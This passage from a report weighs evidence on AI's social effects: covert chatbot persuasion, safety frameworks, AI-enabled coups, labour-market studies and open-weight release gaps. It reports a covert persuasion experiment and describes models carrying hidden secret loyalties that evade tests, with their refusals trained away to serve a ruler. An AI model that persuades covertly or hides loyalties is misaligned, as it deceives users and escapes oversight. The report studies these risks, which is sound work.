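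Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it regularly. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally. Eight weeks later, this had shifted their views by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Another group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them. That shifted their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

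The covert version had few chances to bring up the policy. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the people in that group never saw it mentioned. The rest mostly got passing remarks, with a median of 54 words on the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. Timing probably also explains part of the tenfold difference, because the researchers measured the open argument's effect immediately, before it could fade.

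Political conversations are also rare outside experiments. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. These are shares of conversations, so the share of voters who ever have one must be higher, but the figures aren't evidence of a large audience.

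A weak effect can matter if it reaches enough people. When Velez and colleagues treated their question about basic income as a hypothetical ballot, the covert chatbot shifted the vote by 1 percentage point. The last row of the table applies this shift to an assistant that half of all voters use. The other rows vary the original example.

| Scenario | Voters reached | Shift | Share of shift that lasts | Votes gained |
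|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% | 3 points | One third | 2,000 |
| Model twice as persuasive | 2% | 6 points | One third | 4,000 |
| Conversation many months before the election | 2% | 3 points | 15% | 900 |
| Covert persuasion by a popular assistant | 50% | 1 point | All, measured after eight weeks | 50,000 |

The 50,000 figure is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or negative. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. The effect could also be larger, because they only changed the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model specifically to persuade. The table does show that whoever controls a popular assistant might gain more votes with a weak persuader than a campaign could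 with a strong one, even though a persuasion test would rank the strong one higher.

Covert persuasion also has drawbacks for the company. Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to feel the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Opponents could exploit this by publicising the bias. In an experiment on economic misconceptions, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that a model persuades people less when they see it as politically biased.

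### Persuasion in safety frameworks

OpenAI and Google have moved in opposite directions on persuasion. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy, but the company removed it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would instead address it through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

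According to The Decoder, the revised framework tracks only risks that meet several criteria, including being measurable and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion is easier to measure than most risks, but a gradual change in public opinion is hard to describe as immediate, and voters can change their minds again. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested to Fortune that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. That view is partly reasonable, because the most important unknown is how many people the model reaches, which is a fact about society. But the restrictions and investigations would do little about an open-weight model running on a campaign's own computers.

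Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). To test for this, Google DeepMind (2026) records participants' attitudes, randomly assigns them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two kinds of steering by a model, and then measures their attitudes and behaviour. It measures both how often the model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds.

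Given the petition results, measuring behaviour is a clear improvement on asking only for opinions. But Google's definition is about systematic change, which depends on how widely someone deploys the model, and a laboratory test doesn't measure that. Google still calls the level exploratory, which seems right because a test can only partly check whether a model has reached it.

### Rulers who need fewer people

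Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without much help. Their online summary of the same name notes that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out decisions. Because these people can refuse, stall or warn the public, a ruler can't do things that too many of them would find intolerable. If AI systems did the same work and obeyed only the ruler, that restraint would disappear.

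The argument concerns future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Institutions could build AI workforces loyal only to their leaders, someone could give a system secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the people most likely to attempt a coup, and think one could happen in an established democracy.

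Suppose a coup fails if any one participant refuses, and each participant independently has a 99% chance of obeying. If the coup needs 1,000 people, the chance that all of them obey is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. With 100 people it is 37%, and with 10 people it is 90%. Real refusals aren't independent, since soldiers watch what other soldiers do, and most plots could survive a few defections. But a plot that needs fewer people would still have fewer chances to fail.

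To test the argument, researchers would first have to measure how many people a government can't function without. An average across the whole state would be misleading, because even if AI wrote every police report, officers could still refuse to make arrests. Researchers would have to estimate how long each essential function, including policing, tax collection and military supply, could continue if most of its staff stayed at home. Records of past strikes would help a little, but strikers usually want their employer to survive and may limit the disruption they cause.

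Researchers would also need to know whom the AI systems obey. A developer can test part of this before release by giving a model a job in a simulated ministry, ordering it to help arrest opposition politicians, and counting its refusals. The result would apply only to that version of the model. A government with the weights could train the refusals away, and someone who had built in a secret loyalty would try to hide it from ordinary tests. Finally, researchers would need to know who can give these systems orders, which depends on contracts, laws and passwords as well as the model.

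AI could also make a coup harder. A system that reliably refused unlawful orders might restrain a ruler better than a frightened soldier would. AI depends on people who run power stations, repair data centres and make chips, so a ruler who relied on it would need their cooperation. Whether rulers would need fewer people overall is therefore an empirical question, and testing the model can resolve only a small part of it.

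### Measuring power between states

The simplest measures of national power add up a country's resources. The Composite Index of National Capability, which political scientists have used for decades, averages a country's shares of the world's total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. By 2007 the index put China well ahead of the United States.

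The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in 2018 that totals like this exaggerate the power of populous countries, because their people consume most of what they produce. In his view, power depends on net resources, what is left after a country has paid for production, welfare and its own security. Since nobody records this directly, he used GDP multiplied by GDP per person as a rough substitute. The table compares two invented countries.

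| | Population | GDP per person | GDP | GDP × GDP per person (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 billion | $10,000 | $10 trillion | 100 |
| Country B | 100 million | $60,000 | $6 trillion | 360 |

Country A has the larger economy, but Country B is 3.6 times as powerful by Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per capita. If AI raised B's GDP by 10% and its population stayed the same, its GDP per capita would also rise by 10%, and its score would rise by 21%. If A's GDP also rose by 10% with no change in population, the ratio between the two scores would stay the same. To use this measure before a release, an evaluator would have to forecast how much the model would raise output in both countries, and that forecast would be subject to the same uncertainty about adoption.

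Political scientist Michael Horowitz's 2010 adoption-capacity theory of military power holds that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to reorganise. Rich states can buy expensive equipment quickly, but changing who gets promoted, how units train and what officers think their job is can take a generation. On this theory, publishing a model's weights would remove much of the cost of getting the model but would not reduce the need to reorganise. The armies that reorganise most easily would therefore gain the most, whichever country built the model.

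Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies. In his diffusion theory, countries rise when they spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, across many industries. The country that invents the technology or dominates the newest industry may not be the one that benefits most. Ding puts more weight on training many ordinary engineers than on having a few brilliant scientists.

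One of his cases is the rivalry between Germany and the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led the world in chemistry, and its companies came to make most of the world's synthetic dyes. American science was weaker, but American manufacturers spread machine tools from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, with the help of colleges that trained many mechanical engineers. Someone who ranked the two countries in 1890 by their best chemists would have expected Germany to become the leading economic power, but the United States did. Ranking countries today by their best AI model risks the same mistake. The case is only suggestive, though, because the United States also had more people, land and coal.

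The atomic bomb is good evidence against the idea that adoption matters more than invention. The United States built it in about three years, and it changed the balance of power before nuclear technology had spread through any economy. This is consistent with Horowitz's theory, because the first bombs required a lot of money but little reorganisation of the armed forces. AI could have a similar effect if a single use, such as designing a new weapon or speeding up AI research, gave a state a decisive lead without wide adoption. A pre-release test might detect such a capability, but it would not show how long rivals would take to match it. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, but a state would have no monopoly on such a model if its companies published the weights.

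## What is measured after release

Once people are using a model, researchers can observe who adopts it instead of guessing. AI companies have records of what their customers ask for, payroll companies have records of whom firms hire, and governments publish figures on employment and output. By late 2026 these sources covered about four years of widespread AI use. They show fairly well where people use AI, and that young workers are falling behind in the jobs AI could affect most. But researchers still disagree about how much of this is due to AI, and none of these sources can separate one model's effect from another's.

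### Usage records

For its Economic Index, Anthropic uses a language model to match conversations with Claude to the work tasks in O\*NET. It also separates conversations in which Claude does a task from those in which Claude helps a person do it. OpenAI has published a similar study of ChatGPT. Both studies show what people use AI for, which no test of an unreleased model can show.

The index reports shares of conversations, and a share can fall while use grows. If coding drops from 40% to 30% of conversations while the total number triples, there are 2.25 times as many coding conversations as before. A conversation is also a poor unit of work, since it may be an idle question or a whole day's programming. Each company also has data only on its own customers.

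Outsiders can't check the figures either, because the companies keep the conversations private. Somerstep and colleagues built an open version from WildChat, a public collection of about 3.2 million exchanges with versions of ChatGPT. They kept 1.67 million English chats, judged 47% of them relevant to work and matched these to O\*NET tasks. Only 0.4% of occupations showed AI use in at least three-quarters of their tasks, compared with 4% in Anthropic's data. This doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, because WildChat's users had free access to models that are now old. The team also had fewer conversations, so it had to change the minimum number that counted as use. But with a tenfold difference between them, neither figure can be taken as the depth of AI use in the economy.

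Surveys can cover people regardless of which AI product they use. In Canada, 35.9% of workers used generative AI at work in the year to March 2026, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?*. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France, the country's central bank, and found that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI. The French figure is higher partly because it measures the share of firms instead of workers, and includes firms that are only experimenting.

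The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has asked workers how much time they save by using generative AI. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), Bick, Blandin and Deming reported that users saved 5.4% of their working hours in November 2024. The average saving across all workers, including nonusers, was 1.4%, which they estimated could raise productivity by 1.1%. Potts (2026), in *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*, writes that the bank's research on adoption doesn't match the AI industry's claims, at least for now. The time savings are workers' own estimates, however, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

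### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment studies usually compare occupations by their exposure, an estimate of the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. In a widely used version from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, 0.5 if the model would also need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is roughly the average of its task scores. If four of ten tasks score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, the exposure is about 0.6.

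Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, combined these scores with records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing over 26 million Americans. They followed firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in November 2022). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by 4%, compared with 6%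 for the whole sample.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into jobs exposed to AI. Young workers already in those jobs have not been leaving or losing them any faster than their peers in other jobs. Base pay has hardly diverged between the two groups, but the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The pattern also differs by how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to compare occupations. Employment of young workers grew more slowly where Claude more often did the task itself, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in how often it did so. The effect shrank steadily with workers' age. Where Claude more often helped a person, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. This is the study's best evidence that AI is responsible, because it is hard to see why the effects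 of a general downturn would vary with how people use a chatbot.

French hiring data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms, partly because fewer contracts were ending. Measuring only headcount can therefore miss a fall in hiring. If a firm with 100 employees used to lose and hire ten people a year and now loses and hires seven, its headcount is unchanged, but an applicant's chances are 30% worse.

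In Canada the evidence is weaker. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI. A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI explained the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada found a higher risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations and traced most of the increase to difficulty finding a job. But it dates the rise from after 2019, and AI can't explain the part that came before useful chatbots were available.

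Two other American studies disagree with the payroll results. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to study the summer of 2026, when AI use might first have been wide enough to affect a graduating class. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the conclusion. This doesn't rule out the payroll finding, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and takes one in a restaurant isn't counted as unemployed, even though they may have lost a good deal of income.

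*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 by how much people used Claude for them. It estimates that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the most exposed occupations, with no detectable change in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find little effect on total employment when they pool all ages, but the two studies conflict on pay. The ADP records seem the better evidence on pay because they measure individual workers' base salaries and run to mid-2026, but they leave out bonuses, which could hide part of a fall.

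### How far the 19% applies

Most of these researchers find weak hiring of young people and no large fall in total employment. They disagree more about the size of the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their result against the American Community Survey, a much broader government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the survey. The confidence interval for the survey estimate runs from a gap of 5.5 points to a gap of 1.1 points in the opposite direction.

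In professional, information and financial services, the two sources agree closely, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the discrepancy comes from education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than their peers. Part of that may be an artefact, because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which changed how it weights the answers. ADP's sample also contains few very small firms, and young people may have found work at businesses outside it. The payroll result is therefore fairly convincing for white-collar industries, but applying the 19% to the whole American economy would be a mistake.

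### Separating AI from everything else

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates also discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The table gives their estimates for workers aged 22 to 25, using firms observed since 2018. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

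| Occupations compared on | Employment growth, most exposed group minus least exposed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure only | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Exposure and sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Exposure and remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Exposure and share of graduates | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All of these | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and may not fit the 2022 rate rises well.

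Education matters much more. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and the payroll data don't show whether AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at university or something else has gone wrong for young graduates, such as schooling lost during the pandemic. If AI is replacing that knowledge, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. If something else is the cause, the better estimate is 9 points or less.

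Remote work is also hard to separate from AI because the same jobs tend to suit both. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) makes this connection for France, where it reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs. Firms may hire fewer beginners because they are hard to train over video calls. Lambert and Schindler, whose work Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, found in online profiles and job advertisements that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and hiring. Remote work accounts for little of that link in the payroll data, however.

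The pandemic makes it harder to choose a baseline. Young employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. The decline then continued for more than three years, by about another 17 points, which fits an effect of AI better than a lingering effect of the pandemic.

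Even with perfect data on all of these causes, the comparison would be flawed because the less exposed occupations belong to the same economy. Suppose exposed and unexposed jobs each employ 100 young people, and AI then leads ten new graduates to take unexposed jobs instead of exposed ones. Exposed jobs now employ 90 young people and unexposed jobs employ 110, a gap of 18%, although every graduate has a job. These numbers are invented but close to the real ones, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only about 2%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often people move between more and less exposed jobs, but that doesn't show which first jobs graduates would have taken without AI. The earlier example of the translators had the same problem, but here no experimenter can randomise whole markets.

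Researchers can also compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) do this across 41 countries in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* They separate the effect of higher productivity, which may lead a firm to hire, from the effect of changes in which tasks it needs people for. These comparisons are difficult because firms choose whether to adopt AI. Lee (2026), in *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, points out that a shortage of workers can lead a firm to invest in AI, so hiring may affect adoption as much as the reverse. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

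The 19% is also hard to apply to a decision about releasing one model, because it describes the whole period. Developers have released dozens of models since 2022, often within weeks of each other, and many firms use several. Nobody can say how much smaller the figure would be if, for example, OpenAI had never released GPT-5.

### Output and sales

Output statistics could in principle show the gain from AI directly. According to Insee (2026), the French statistics office, employment in the sectors most exposed to AI, especially computer programming, has fallen over two years in both France and the United States, while value added has risen. Value added is what a firm produces minus what it buys from others, so these sectors are producing more per worker. AI replacing workers would produce this pattern, but a sector that hired too many people in 2021 and then cut staff would show a similar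 one.

The effect is harder to find in whole economies. American productivity growth often changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next, while Acemoglu estimated AI's contribution at less than 0.07% a year. An effect ten times as large could be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, and because of the J-curve, even a fall in measured productivity might hide useful investment. Lee notes that official statistics also arrive late and rely on surveys that fewer people answer.

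Researchers can survey firms instead. Genre and Parpais found that 31% of French firms using generative AI had already seen productivity gains. Since two-thirds of firms used it, that is about a fifth of all firms surveyed. Firms expected larger gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment, but no significant fall in their own selling prices. If they are right about prices, they will keep much of the saving as profit, unlike the competing firms in the earlier example. But each firm may be assuming that its rivals will not cut prices first.

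Sales figures for AI companies are available much sooner. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Customers are unlikely to keep paying for something useless. He found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Todd acknowledges that part of this acceleration may only reflect which companies were growing. In the table, one invented company triples its sales every year and another multiplies them by ten, so their combined growth rate rises even though neither company's own rate changes.

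| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 3.6-fold |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 190 | 4.8-fold |
| 3 | 270 | 1,000 | 1,270 | 6.7-fold |

The total accelerates because the faster-growing company makes up more of it each year. Annualized rates can also exaggerate a short burst of growth. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026, which means it tripled in that period.

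Companies don't all count sales in the same way. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company passes $50 on to the developer, the developer may report either figure. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion. Axios explained in October that this figure included the full value of sales through partners, as Anthropic's does, and that OpenAI's usual method gave a figure $20 billion lower. If OpenAI's revenue grows three- to fourfold a year, as Todd says, the difference equals about three months of growth, but anyone comparing OpenAI with Anthropic could easily have misjudged which had more revenue.

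Sales also measure what customers pay rather than what they gain. If competition from open-weight models halves the price of a service and customers use 50% more of it, revenue falls by a quarter even though customers benefit more.

### How earlier predictions fared

The best-known prediction is in Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). They asked experts which of 70 occupations computers could take over, then used an algorithm to extend the answers to 702 occupations based on the skills each requires. They concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that people with the same job title do different things. Their own estimate, based on individual workers' tasks, was about 9% across 21 OECD countries.

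Georgieff and Milanez (2021) tested automation-risk scores in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, using OECD data from 21 countries. Since 2012, employment had grown by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones, so the scores had some success at predicting which jobs would grow more slowly. They did not predict total employment, which had risen in every country, and by more in countries with higher average risk. Frey and Osborne had estimated what share of jobs could technically be automated, but many readers took their 47% as a forecast of unemployment.

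The scores also went out of date as the technology changed. Frey and Osborne gave software developers about a 4% chance of automation because the work requires originality. Developers are now among the workers most exposed to AI. An evaluator who used the 2013 scores to choose which occupations to check for the effects of language models would have overlooked them.

Newer exposure scores, designed for language models, have predicted fairly well who uses AI. In the Canadian survey, 53.8% of workers in highly exposed jobs where AI complements human skills, such as medicine and engineering, used generative AI, compared with 14.2% in jobs with low exposure, such as the skilled trades. As with EconEvals, the scores are less informative about how much people use it.

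The exposure scores have also had some success in predicting the hiring of young people. Eloundou and colleagues published their scores in 2023, before most of the changes that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe, and the two most exposed groups of occupations later did clearly worse than the other three. But the last row of the earlier table weakens this result. Once researchers know an occupation's share of graduates, its sensitivity to interest rates and its suitability for remote work, they can't be confident that its AI exposure adds anything to the prediction. The scores have predicted very little about total employment so far, and the two American studies disagree about pay.

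These studies all concern occupations. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether a better score means a larger effect on the economy, and none of the studies tests that for time horizons, GDPval or the Remote Labor Index. Testing it would be hard because dozens of models are in use at overlapping times and there is only one economic history to compare them with. Sales of individual models might be the most practical outcome to try first, if companies were willing to publish figures calculated in the same way.

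Including costs would probably improve the predictions. In a robotics study that Anthropic published in September 2026, machines could do about three-quarters of physical tasks but could compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of all physical tasks. Someone who measured only capability would have concluded that most manual work was about to disappear.

The gap is likely to be smaller for office work, because a language model needs no new machinery at each workplace. It can also close suddenly if prices fall. Before release, a developer already knows roughly what its model costs to run. It could report the cost of each acceptable piece of work, including the time people spend checking it, alongside the model's score. This would remove one known source of error from the forecast, though it would still leave out regulation, reorganisation and rivals.

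## Evidence available when open weights are being considered

By the time a developer is ready to publish a model's weights, people have usually been using closed models of similar ability for some months. Their experience is evidence about what the open model may do. How much it helps depends on the length of the gap and on how differently people will use a model they can run themselves.

### How long the gap is

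*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score on an index of general ability and the release of an open model with the same score. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, because closed models had improved and no better open model had appeared. The 64 days matter more for a decision about release, because that is how long a comparable closed model had been available to learn from when the weights were published. The gap at release was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model.

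The gap is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that the best open model matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that the two models performed about equally well on three simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

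These figures depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks, but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Perhaps developers of open models tune them more closely to public tests. If so, an evaluator should compare an open model with a closed one that is older than the public scores suggest. That older model would also have a longer record of use.

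An open model may have almost no record of use before its weights are released. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot began selling access on October 23, 12 days before the weights were due. On another general index, Kimi already scored above every closed model he listed except Claude Opus 5.5. If an open model ever overtakes all the closed ones, there will be no earlier use of an equally capable model to study, and its developer would have to sell access for a few months before releasing the weights to produce that evidence.

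### What a few months can show

Three months is long enough to see who starts using a model and what they pay, but far too short to see how the model affects an economy.

| Evidence | Available in three months? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What people use the model for | Yes | Only the developer has the records |
| Prices and sales | Yes | They show what customers pay, not what they gain |
| Time saved and time spent checking | Yes, at the first firms to adopt | Early adopters are unusual |
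| Speed of the developer's own research | Partly | Effects on the next model may take three to six months |
| Reorganisation of typical firms | No | It takes years |
| Employment, wages and national output | No | Nobody can isolate one model's effect |
| Shifts in power between states | No | There is no agreed measure |

The payroll data illustrate how difficult it would be to measure the effect in the employment row before release. Even with every model in use, the employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs widened by only about one percentage point every three months.

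Using a model internally before release gives its developer more time to gather evidence. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A developer that used such a model for two months before selling it would have five months of evidence about research speed when outsiders had three. But the developer considering an open release is often a competitor and won't see that evidence.

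### Why closed use is an imperfect guide

Suppose a company receives 100,000 routine emails a month, and each one sorted by a model saves 3 cents of staff time. A closed model costs 4 cents per email, so the company doesn't use it. An open model that does the work equally well costs 1 cent, so the company uses it for all 100,000. The closed model's usage records would have shown no demand from this company. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread in this kind of repetitive automation.

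Running an open model on a company's own computers would also remove part of the privacy obstacle that Wan and colleagues found. A hospital that has never sent a patient record to an AI company might still use a model that runs on its own servers.

A closed developer's hardware can limit use as well. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling an earlier model, Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Usage figures from those days would mainly have reflected how many chips Moonshot had. After the weights were published, anyone with suitable hardware could add capacity.

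Open weights also reach people whom a closed developer would turn away. Willison (2026) criticised Anthropic's plan to make Fable 5 quietly less effective at certain AI development work, which the company justified by the danger of AI improving itself. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but that share may include the rival AI developers with the most to gain. Their experience with Fable 5 would therefore understate how much an equally capable open model could speed up their research. Safeguards against misuse disappear too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in one evaluation.

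Most of these differences mean that evidence from closed use understates the effects an open model will have. One difference biases the evidence in the other direction, because customers of a closed model often buy a finished product with tools and support. A small firm that downloads the weights has to build or buy those separately, and may get less from the weights than its rivals get from a subscription.

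### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposes preparing during the "adaptation buffer", the time between seeing a dangerous ability coming and seeing it spread. She argues that training the best model gets more expensive each year, but reproducing any given level of ability gets cheaper. An ability that first required a world-class computing cluster often needs only a gaming chip within a couple of years. A government trying to keep that ability from everyone dangerous would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success.

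During the buffer, governments and companies could strengthen the computer systems of power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by holding back open versions of new capabilities for a limited time, and that researchers could do so by forecasting capabilities earlier, for example with uplift trials. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that adaptation should complement limits on the models themselves.

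Toner writes about misuse, but her idea also applies to labour substitution, where the buffer may be longer. A hacker can use new weights on the day they appear. If a typical insurer takes two years to reorganise its claims department, and open weights follow closed ones by three months, a government has about 27 months from the closed release before claims staff feel most of the effect. Slow adoption delays the evidence, but it also leaves time to expand retraining or unemployment insurance. Cheap open models could speed up adoption, so counting on the full two years would be unwise.

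The idea works badly for advantage between rivals. Toner says her argument doesn't apply to policies aimed at the most advanced systems rather than at a fixed level of ability, and a state that wants to stay ahead cares about those systems. If it has a model six months before its rival does, those six months are the advantage, and the rival can't recover them by adapting later.

### A score that triggers a review

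A regulator without a forecast could still use a proxy to decide which models to review. Suppose developers plan 100 open-weight releases, of which 10 would seriously disrupt an industry and 90 would not. The regulator reviews every model that scores above a threshold on an occupational test, and its reviews are always correct. A lower threshold catches more of the 10 but delays more of the 90. The last three columns show the total harm from misses and needless delays, counting each needless delay as 1 and varying the value assigned to a miss.

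| Trigger | Disruptive models missed | Harmless models delayed | Total cost if a miss costs 3 | If a miss costs 10 | If a miss costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 4 | 9 | 21 | 49 | 129 |
| Medium score | 2 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 78 |
| Low score | 1 | 36 | 39 | 46 | 66 |

The best trigger depends on how bad a miss is compared with a delay. If a miss is 3 times as bad, the high trigger is best. The medium trigger is best at 10 times, and the low one at 30 times. Because nobody can recall published weights, there is a case for treating a miss as much worse than a delay and accepting many false alarms. With the low trigger, 36 of the 45 reviews would be of harmless models.

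Anthropic makes a similar choice with the classifiers that block dangerous requests to Fable 5. It deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). But a company can adjust its classifiers after seeing many requests, while a regulator would see a few dozen releases a year. The error rates in the table are also invented, because no study has established how well any occupational score predicts disruption.

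The Remote Labor Index shows how easily a review trigger could give the wrong result. With a trigger at 15%, GPT-5.5 would have gone to review based on the automated judge's score but not the human judges' score. Claude Fable 5 scored above 15%, but export controls had cut its test short, leaving 22 projects untested. 新智元 reports that if it had failed all of them, its score would have been 14.6%, below the trigger.

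A review is also useful only if it can produce evidence that the score did not. In three months, a reviewer could measure how long early users of a comparable closed model spend checking its output, and calculate how much open weights would lower the price. Spending those months waiting for employment statistics would waste them.

### Thresholds based on results

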